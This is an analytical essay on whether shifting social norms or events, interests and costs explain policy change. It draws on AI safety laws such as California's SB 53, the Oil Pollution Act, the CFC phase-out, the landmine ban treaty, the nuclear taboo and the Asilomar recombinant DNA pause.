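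A company may also promise less once the law holds it to its promises. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone isn't enough to show that the law influenced the decision.

New York's experience gives some support to both sides. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, without that ban and with lower fines. The rewritten version is still stricter than SB 53 in places. For example, it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. SB 53 helped a second state to act, but it also gave opponents of the stricter bill a milder alternative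 to settle on. Industry lobbying and President Trump's threats against state AI laws also created pressure for a weaker law, so SB 53 may not have been decisive.

The White House accord of September 2026 went beyond SB 53 in one respect, calling for an external auditor, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 before passing it. But the accord isn't binding, and the Hugging Face incident that summer could explain the call for an auditor even if California had no influence on it.

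Most people have probably not heard of SB 53, so it is unlikely to have changed what they think their neighbours believe. Any norm it has built so far is more likely to be among developers, their lawyers and legislators in other states. For them, enforcement may matter more than the text. *Expressive Enforcement* argues that much of a law's expressive impact depends on how officials enforce it. If companies could break the law without consequence, they would learn that frameworks are optional.

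Advocates can reduce the risk that a modest law will weaken support for a stronger one by telling people how little the modest law does. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that nudged households towards green energy. The effect disappeared when people were told how little the mild measure would achieve. Supporters of stricter AI rules who praise SB 53 as a landmark may therefore make their next bill harder to pass.

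## Could events, interests or costs explain the change instead?

Events, interests and costs often explain much of the change. A disaster can determine when a law passes, organised interests can determine what goes into it, and an industry may stop resisting once it can profit from the alternative. In a related criticism of the Overton window, Laura Marsh argued in The New Republic that nobody can understand the movements behind Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders without looking at the economic and cultural circumstances that produced them.

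### Kingdon's window is a moment

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984 after studying federal health and transport policy. As Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain, he thought that policy changes markedly only when three things come together:

- a problem that has policymakers' attention
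- a worked-out proposal that specialists consider feasible and acceptable
- politicians with a motive and an opportunity to act, which depend on the national mood, interest groups and changes of government

Kingdon called these "streams" because each develops largely on its own. They meet in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Attention usually moves on before anyone can write a good law from scratch. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says the strongest proposals are thoroughly thought out and easy to implement, and such proposals take time to prepare. Kingdon therefore emphasised policy entrepreneurs, whom he compared to "surfers waiting for the big wave". They prepare a solution in advance and look for a problem to attach it to.

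Overton's window is a range of policies, while Kingdon's is a period of time, so a policy can be inside Overton's window for decades without Kingdon's ever opening. Kingdon did think that ideas become acceptable gradually, a process he called softening up. But he meant acceptable to the officials, researchers and lobbyists who specialise in a subject, and the public may never hear about the ideas.

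Cairney and Jones note that people have applied Kingdon's framework to nearly every kind of place and policy, mostly superficially. That flexibility makes the framework hard to test. Once a law has passed, anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a motive that came before it, much as the Mackinac Center can always conclude that the law was inside the Overton window.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made a more testable claim in 1993. They argued that policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes in bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Legislatures can attend to only a few subjects at once, so most problems grow unattended. Let $G_t$ be the gap between present policy and what conditions call for, and $C$ the size of gap needed to get the legislature's attention. A simple version of the idea is

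$$\Delta P_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G_t < C \\ G_t & \text{if } G_t \geq C \end{cases}$$

If the gap grows by 1 a year and $C$ is 10, policy stays the same for nine years and then jumps by 10. A disaster that temporarily lowers $C$ to 5 in the fifth year would produce a jump of only 5. In Wlezien's thermostat model, by contrast, the government closes part of the gap every year. Baumgartner and Jones also thought that radical ideas could sometimes skip the softening up that Kingdon described, if the decision moved to a committee or agency less committed to the old policy.

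In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", his term for sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. He found that their political effects differ. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had visible victims and led to a law. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had intangible effects, happened during an already polarised debate, and led to less political change.

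If a sudden event explains a law, the law should pass within a year or two of the event, even if people's views on the policy had hardly changed. Much of its text should also come from drafts written before the event. The social-norms account doesn't predict either pattern.

### Fourteen years of oil-spill bills

On 16 March 1989 Walter Jones, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, introduced a bill to make oil companies pay for spills. Eight days later the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed a much-expanded version of the bill the following year as the Oil Pollution Act.

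Congress had been considering the main idea since at least 1975, when Jones's committee held its first hearings on such a law (Jones, 1989, *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*). The committee wanted spillers to be liable for the damage and a fund financed by the industry to cover the rest. The House passed some version of this in five of the next six Congresses, including by 322 votes to 59 in 1977 and by 288 to 11 in 1980. The policy was well inside the Overton window by Lehman's definition, since hundreds of politicians voted for it and had little reason to fear their voters.

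The oil-spill bill kept failing because the House and Senate couldn't agree on whether federal law should override the states' spill laws. In 1980 the bill also had to compete for attention with toxic waste, after the Love Canal scandal in New York State. Jones's allies attached it to the waste legislation, but negotiators dropped the oil provisions and kept the nickname "Superfund", which had first referred to the oil fund. The Reagan administration then opposed the bill until 1984.

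Several disasters during those years did not end the deadlock, even though a bill was ready. The *Argo Merchant* spilled an estimated 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in 1976, and the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million off France in 1978. The Ixtoc I well blowout in Mexican waters in 1979 released even more. The *Exxon Valdez* may have had more effect because its oil covered an American shoreline. The Santa Barbara spill of 1969 had done the same, and it helped produce a more limited law in 1970.

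Even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress nearly missed its chance to act. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House followed in November, by 375 votes to 5, but negotiations over the two versions dragged on. *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported that little had happened for months and that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push lawmakers to finish. According to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, both chambers approved the final text unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. The law left state liability rules in place. Jones had won a committee vote to override those rules as late as June 1989, so the spills ended the old dispute partly by making his side concede.

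The act also required double hulls, a second skin that can keep oil in when something pierces the first. This was another old proposal. Senator Warren Magnuson had introduced a bill for double bottoms, a partial version, in January 1975. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC*, an article on a National Research Council study of tanker design, quotes the study's chair as saying that a double hull would not have prevented the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because the impact would have punctured both layers. Although the council concluded that double hulls would reduce spills overall, Congress was applying an existing solution to a disaster it didn't quite fit, as Kingdon would expect.

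The National Academies describe the act as largely a response to public concern about the spill. But the earlier votes suggest that the liability fund had been acceptable long before then, so this response doesn't clearly support the social-norms account. The spill mainly drew attention to the issue, which led politicians to treat the fund as urgent.

One famous law passed after a disaster is little evidence of how often disasters lead to new laws, because disasters that changed nothing are seldom written about. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries over eight years and found that neither the number nor the severity of natural disasters was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Technological disasters such as oil spills may have more effect, because a company is easier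 to blame than an earthquake. Still, the finding is a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe will change policy without a campaign.

### Small groups with much to lose

Why would a bill that most people like need a disaster at all? The economist Mancur Olson gave an answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People contribute to a shared cause when their own benefit from contributing exceeds their own cost. If a contribution changes the chance of success by $\Delta p$, success is worth $v$ to the contributor, and contributing costs $c$, a self-interested person contributes only if

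$$\Delta p \times v > c$$

Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 250 million people $4 each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. One company can spend $1 million on lobbyists who cut the rule's chances by two percentage points. That cut is worth $2 million to the company, so the lobbying is worth paying for even if the other four contribute nothing. Even a citizen who could shift the odds just as far would gain only 8 cents, less than it costs to mail a letter to Congress.

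George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries not only block rules they dislike but also seek rules that restrict competition, such as licences that keep newcomers out of a trade. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, quote his claim that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (the industry's). According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler relied on Olson's reasoning that a small group of producers will organise more effectively than scattered consumers.

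If Stigler's theory is right, popular laws should stall when they hurt a concentrated industry, and unpopular or obscure laws should pass when they help one. The detailed provisions of laws should also favour established firms. Gilens and Page's disputed finding about the influence of interest groups is consistent with this. But Stigler's own evidence was thin. Another essay in ProMarket calls his empirical work crude and notes that it rested on two brief case studies, of state rules for trucking and for occupational licences. His theory also does not easily explain laws that passed despite an industry's opposition, such as the Oil Pollution Act.

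*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers a way to predict when industries lose. Its main finding, stated in the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Culpepper examined the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters followed. In what he calls quiet politics, organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributes this to their lobbying skill and to legislators' deference to them, rather than to campaign donations.

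The fight over double bottoms looks like quiet politics for most of its history. The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989) describes how oil and shipping interests defeated the 1970s proposals. At an international conference in 1978, only France, which had just suffered the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, supported the American plan. The Coast Guard, whose expertise Congress relied on, was lukewarm. William Benkert, who led its delegation, said it lacked a "strong, overpowering statistical case". After that defeat, nobody introduced another double-bottom bill for about a decade.

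Public attention didn't overcome the industry's opposition at once. In August 1989, five months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Senate rejected a double-hull amendment by 51 votes to 48. Congress made double hulls a legal requirement a year later, before there was an international norm. Other governments followed in 1992, when the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency behind the 1978 conference, adopted a similar rule for new tankers worldwide, following an American proposal.

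Business can win even when an issue gets public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses three Swiss referendums. Business lost those on immigration and executive pay but won the one on an inheritance tax. It opposed the tax almost unanimously and described it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, a description the press adopted. Culpepper thinks weaker groups can win when they attract media coverage, and that business has less control over what the coverage says when it is divided. He also notes that strong trade unions, not only companies, can use quiet politics.

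In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Taeku Lee connect this theory to events. They argue that people often favour regulating large companies without thinking about it much, and that a scandal can turn this "latent opinion" into anger. According to Prospect, they noticed the pattern while studying the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial rules that followed the 2008 crash, and concluded that even the crash had not been enough by itself. Culpepper told the Kellogg Institute that scandals reveal a desire for economic regulation. If so, a scandal can change policy without first changing what most people favour. But the host of Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* cautions that scandals have a mixed record of leading to new policy, especially in the United States.

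### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

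People tell the story as a triumph of public concern, of science or of cheap substitutes. The dates, mostly from Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, fit none of these alone:

| Period | Science | Public concern | DuPont's position | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone (1974) | High; consumer brands begin dropping CFC sprays (1975) | Asks for two to three years of research before any rules | Other propellants work in sprays; refrigerants are harder to replace |
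| 1979–84 | Predicted ozone loss falls from 16% to 2–4% | Low | Fights wider rules and stops funding research on alternatives | Candidates known, but too toxic or costly |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole (1985); its cause is disputed | High again | Backs international limits (September 1986) | Industry says it could develop them within five years |
| 1987–88 | Aircraft measurements link chlorine to the hole; a panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere (March 1988) | Campaigners demand a complete phase-out | Supports the treaty, then promises to end production (March 1988) | Leading candidate still needs years of safety tests |

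The explanation from costs starts with DuPont, which could profit from restrictions on CFCs. By the 1980s the two main CFCs earned little, and the company had to give large customers discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, in a market that only a few firms had the skill to enter. No customer would pay that while CFCs were still legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Its customers had limited reason to oppose restrictions. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $18, or less than 4 per cent, as long as manufacturers had time to adapt their equipment.

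This also fits Stigler's theory. Fewer than six large producers stood to gain, while small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose. DuPont preferred an international treaty to stricter American rules that would have bound it and spared its foreign competitors. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues that the chemical industry always meant to control the market for replacements. It quotes an earlier DuPont statement that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

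Cost can't explain the timing of the change. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont knew of possible substitutes by then. Yet it organised opposition to wider regulation in 1980 and then abandoned its research on alternatives. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and industry officials thought strict American rules were inevitable unless they acted. The substitutes still weren't ready. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont's main candidate, 134a, needed at least five more years of safety tests. So while substitutes helped bring about regulation, the expectation of regulation also helped bring substitutes to market.

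Public concern had also helped make CFCs unprofitable. When Johnson Wax and other consumer brands abandoned CFC sprays in 1975, they put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers ended up with more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted prices didn't rise for over a decade. A researcher who looked only at 1986 would conclude that DuPont was acting on profit, and would miss that consumers had reduced those profits ten years before.

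DuPont's managers said they had followed the science, and their announcement in March 1988 came within a week of the panel's report. But Maxwell and Briscoe think management had effectively chosen to move to substitutes in 1986. Governments also signed the treaty before the strongest evidence on the cause of the ozone hole arrived. Scientists still mattered, because without them nobody would have known about the hole.

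Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. One case can't prove that, because we can't see how the 1980s would have gone without the ozone hole or without DuPont. I think the hole mostly explains the treaty's timing, and DuPont's prospects mostly explain why it met so little resistance. Public concern made the threat of American regulation believable, and without that threat DuPont would probably have kept selling CFCs.

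The industry also had limited control over the outcome. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of DuPont's substitutes. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Maxwell and Briscoe warned against treating the treaty as a model for climate policy, where the costs would fall on concentrated industries and the benefits would be spread widely.

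### When the explanations need one another

Advocates had made the oil-spill liability fund acceptable to politicians long before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. That work took 14 years to produce a law, but it gave Congress a tested bill when the spill made the subject urgent. Without one, Congress might have turned to hearings or to whatever other proposal was ready. Campaigners who expect an AI incident to create an opening for legislation have the same reason to draft their bill beforehand.

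The social-norms account is most useful here for explaining which proposals are available when an opportunity for change arises. COVID-19 restrictions were an exception because they became acceptable without a long campaign.

An industry can defeat a popular proposal for years while few people are watching, but an accident can draw public attention and make that harder for a while. How hard the industry fights depends partly on what the change would cost it. A campaign may therefore win more support and still achieve nothing if the issue stays obscure, and a company with a substitute to sell may help it more than another million sympathisers would.

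To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to measure support and salience separately, starting before the event. They can then compare places that had similar disasters but different bills ready, or compare places that had a disaster with places that had similar bills ready but no disaster.

| Explanation | Predicted order of events | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Acceptable opinion shifts, politicians adjust, the law passes | Actual or perceived support rises well before the law, with no disaster or change in costs |
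| Events | Specialists prepare a proposal, a disaster draws attention, the law passes | Support was already high or barely moves; similar places without the disaster don't act |
| Interests | Groups with the most at stake organise, and policy follows their wishes until the public starts watching | Popular proposals fail while salience is low, then pass when it rises, with support unchanged |
| Costs | The old product loses value or a substitute becomes promising, industry resistance weakens, the law passes | Companies best placed to sell the substitute change sides first, while less prepared rivals resist |

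## Have norms kept states from using powerful technologies?

Norms have helped keep states from using some technologies, but the clearest successes involve technologies that most states didn't need. Norms restrained governments much less when a forbidden weapon became more valuable to them or when they could develop one in secret. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to judge. No state has used one in war since August 1945, and scholars disagree about whether moral revulsion is a major reason.

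Voters can't remove a foreign government, so the social-norms account must include a different source of pressure to explain how states behave. It works only if governments care what other governments think of them, or what their own citizens will think once other governments object.

### How a norm spreads between states

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a "life cycle" that runs from emergence through a cascade to internalisation. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons:

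| Stage | Main actors | Motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, usually working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Governments, international organisations, networks of campaigners | Wanting to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of | Praise, criticism, sometimes sanctions |
| Internalisation | Professions and officials | Habit and training | People stop debating it |

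The protection of medics in war went through all three stages. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. After governments signed the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped them teach the rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Few people now argue about whether medics deserve protection.

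A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade. Before that point, governments rarely adopt a norm unless a movement at home demands it, but afterward many adopt it without that demand. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The adopters also have to include some critical states, those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. By their account, 20 states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, about a third of all states at the time, and some 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

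They admit that nobody has explained why norms tip. Faster adoption doesn't by itself show that a threshold exists. Suppose that states simply copy one another, so that the share of adopters $A$ grows as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA(1-A)$$

where $k$ measures how readily they copy. Going from 1 per cent to a third then takes almost three times as long as going from a third to two thirds, although nothing special happens at a third. The Second World War may also explain some of the rush after 1930, since France, Italy and Japan all gave women the vote as they rebuilt their governments around its end.

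### Resistance and circular reasoning

The norm life cycle model gives little role to the opponents of norm entrepreneurs. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls people who defend the existing norm "antipreneurs" and argues that they have large advantages when that norm is well established. He describes a campaign to write labour standards into world trade rules. Opponents, mainly in developing countries, called this protectionism by the rich world, and the campaign largely failed.

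Bloomfield also thinks that resistance to norms looks futile because scholars have mostly studied norms that spread. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one failure, an international temperance campaign run by many of the same people who fought for women's suffrage. They suggest that it failed because norms spread best when they promote equality or protect vulnerable people from physical harm. That may be right, but drink also harmed families, and someone studying the resistance would look at brewers, distillers and the governments that taxed them.

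The life-cycle account can also become circular. If a researcher infers a norm against a weapon from the fact that states don't use it, the norm can't then explain why they don't. The Mackinac Center's account of Prohibition has the same flaw. Finnemore and Sikkink try to avoid this by looking for how states justify their actions. They reason that the United States wouldn't have felt it had to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea if no norm existed. Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, an anonymous set of student notes, still accuses them of "gross tautology" for writing that slavery depended on people's belief that it was appropriate.

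Looking for justifications seems to me the right approach, but it shows only that a government expects objections, not how much it would give up to avoid them. The idea of a critical state has a similar weakness. A ban on land mines plainly achieves less without the United States, Russia and China, so all three look critical by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. The norm spread anyway, and anyone who decides which states were critical after seeing the result will never find a counterexample to the theory.

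### The land-mine ban

Armies treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons for most of the twentieth century, even though anyone who steps on one can set it off, including a child years after the war has ended. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price traced how campaigners made the mines disreputable within about five years.

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They and the Red Cross publicised estimates of the number of victims and photographs of people who had lost limbs. They also attached their demand for a ban to rules that governments already accepted, which Price calls grafting. The laws of war already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and most governments already condemned chemical weapons. Armies therefore had to explain why they needed mines, and many couldn't do so convincingly.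 In 1996, a Red Cross study endorsed by dozens of military officers concluded that the military value of mines did not justify the harm.

Campaigners first sought a ban on mines through a United Nations forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In May 1996, its members agreed only to new restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he ended the conference by inviting governments to come back within 14 months and sign a complete ban.

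Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban on landmines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, came to support it in mid-1997. South Africa had already announced its own ban in February, and its support carried moral weight because Nelson Mandela was president. At the final negotiations in Oslo that September, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply. The other delegations refused, and the United States was not among the 122 states that signed the treaty in December.

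Axworthy's deadline would have produced this cascade-like rush of signatures even if governments had made up their minds at a steady pace. Many of the signatories also had few mines or no use for them. The United States, which never joined the treaty, provides better evidence of a norm. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that for more than two decades the United States produced no new mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. No treaty required any of this. But American forces had plenty of other weapons, and the United States had refused to give up mines in Korea, where it said it still needed them.

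Members of the treaty also gave up mines they already had. According to Global Rift, which cites the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. An army that only wanted to look respectable could have kept its mines in storage, so the destruction is fairly good evidence that most members did more than adopt the policy on paper.

### Russia's neighbours leave

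In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. They cited growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed, and all five countries were out by the end of February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The United States also changed course in December 2025, when its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world.

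Ukraine is still a member, since the treaty doesn't let a country withdraw in the middle of a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, but the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this either. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently dropped by drones.

The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, so the norm hasn't collapsed. But the five governments that left had not internalised it in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because they reopened the question as soon as mines looked useful again. None of the five became a full member before 2003, and Finland and Poland did so only in 2012. Under Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle model, we would expect such late joiners to have joined to gain acceptance. But fear of Russia could also explain why these countries were slow to join and quick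 to leave.

Norway also borders Russia, but it hosted the 1997 negotiations for the Mine Ban Treaty and has stayed in it. Its early commitment may have made leaving harder. But mines may also be less useful there than in Poland, because Norway's border with Russia is short, Arctic and thinly populated.

Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether states are following the norm against landmines, because explosives can injure people years after armies leave them behind. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) adds that 1,891 of the casualties were in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines. Syria's total rose by more than half, mostly because people were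 returning to areas where the fighting had stopped.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral stigma helped stop the United States from using nuclear weapons after 1945. US restraint in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War is harder to explain by deterrence, or fear of retaliation, which is the usual explanation, because the enemies in those wars had no nuclear weapons.

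Tannenwald examined what officials said as well as what they did, which keeps her argument from being circular. At a meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that they felt constrained by it. Tannenwald argues that by 1991 senior officials barely considered nuclear weapons an option, and that many thought using them would go against what the United States stood for.

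Other explanations fit much of the same record. In the 1960s, scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that they would bring little military advantage and might invite retaliation. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff work out how many nuclear weapons it would take to destroy an Iraqi division spread across the desert. It would have taken a considerable number, and Powell later wrote that this left him in no doubt that they were impractical. T. V. Paul (2009) prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up partly because breaking it would encourage others to do the same. Leaders who accept this tradition still weigh costs and benefits, whereas a taboo is supposed to stop them from doing so.

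In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) tested whether the American public has a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Participants read an invented news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the researchers varied the conventional strike's chance. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had a 45 per cent chance, about 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike.

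Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly judge them by their military usefulness. Many of those who opposed the nuclear strike worried about the precedent it would set, as Paul would expect. But nearly half the participants would accept half the chance of stopping a terrorist bomb to avoid using a nuclear weapon. This suggests the aversion is stronger than the researchers concluded, though it isn't a taboo in the strict sense.

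Sagan and Valentino (2017) made the choice starker in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, the United States could continue a ground war against Iran that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to end it by bombing an Iranian city. The share who preferred to bomb the city depended on the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill:

| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the ground war |
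|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

When the number of deaths was the same, making the weapon nuclear lowered support by 11 percentage points. Participants objected to nuclear weapons as such, but most were willing to kill 100,000 civilians with one.

Later studies suggest that these answers depend on what people are thinking about when they give them. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found less support for a nuclear strike when participants read more about what it would do to its victims. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) reran part of the Iran study and found that support for bombing civilians fell when the questionnaire prompted people to consider the laws of war. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found that effectiveness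 mattered in all four, so the basic result wasn't limited to Americans.

These surveys strongly challenge the idea that voters would punish a president for using a nuclear weapon. They are weaker evidence about Tannenwald's main claim, which concerns officials. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the experts and officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario gave them a reason to. A survey also tells participants the chance of success, while a real president would have to guess it and would hear from frightened allies. In 1950, for example, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington after President Truman said the United States was considering using the bomb in Korea.

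A norm among officials can restrain a government even if most citizens don't share it, but it may be fragile. If a future president learned from polls that the public would approve of breaking the norm, one of the expected penalties for doing so would disappear.

### The scientists who paused

Biologists restrained themselves in 1974 without a treaty. A few years earlier, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected because the virus caused tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment. As it became easier to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

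The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, and some would need weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

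Scientists seem to have kept to the pause, but they gave up little. It lasted less than eight months, covered only some experiments and began before anyone had a product to sell. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976. Its scientists helped make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the drug went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s.

The rules hindered researchers more once several teams were racing to make insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had to destroy its results because it had used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet certified. A Harvard team took its work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because it needed a more secure facility. Genentech's partners avoided the tightest restrictions by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The government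 began to relax the rules at the end of the 1970s, after the feared accidents had failed to happen.

The organisers of Asilomar left military uses of genetic engineering off the agenda, and the meeting did nothing to limit them. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later, but it had no system of inspections. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and the Soviet Union joined the convention, yet its government was secretly building a huge programme to develop genetically engineered weapons. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

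Berg doubted that the method would work as well in other fields. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules early, warning that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate the research.

### When abstaining is worth it

These cases suggest a rough rule for when a government that hasn't internalised a norm will respect it anyway. Let $v$ be the value of the forbidden technology to the government and $w$ the value of the best permitted substitute. Let $p$ be the chance that others find out about a violation and $s$ the penalty if they do. The government abstains as long as

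$$ps \geq v - w$$

Suppose $v$ is 10, $w$ is 8, $s$ is 4 and $p$ is 0.9. The government would gain only 2 by breaking the norm and the expected penalty is 3.6, so it abstains. If a hostile neighbour raises $v$ to 13, the gain rises to 5 and the government abandons the norm, as Finland and Poland did. If $v$ stays at 10 but $p$ is only 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and the government cheats in secret, as the Soviet Union did. Major powers raise $s$ when they support a norm, so a small country that breaks one alongside the United States faces a smaller penalty than one that breaks it alone.

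| Case | Would others notice? | Cost of abstaining | Substitutes | Major powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines, most treaty members | Often, from the victims | Low | Other weapons | Britain and France joined; the US, Russia and China didn't | Held |
| Land mines, five of Russia's neighbours | Yes, they left openly | Rose after 2022 | Governments judged them inadequate | The US loosened its own limits | Abandoned |
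| Nuclear weapons in war | Immediately | Probably low in most wars so far | Increasingly accurate conventional weapons | None has used one since 1945 | Held |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Probably, on publication | A few months' delay | Safer experiments | American scientists led it | Held |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hardly | High, in the government's view | Nuclear weapons | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union joined the ban | Broken in secret |

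Norms held in the three cases where states gave up little by abstaining, so these cases don't show whether norms hold when a technology is very valuable. The CFC treaty doesn't show this either, because DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes. The nuclear record might be an exception. But nobody knows how a government would behave if a nuclear weapon were clearly the only way to avoid losing a major war, and the survey experiments suggest that the public wouldn't stop it from using one.

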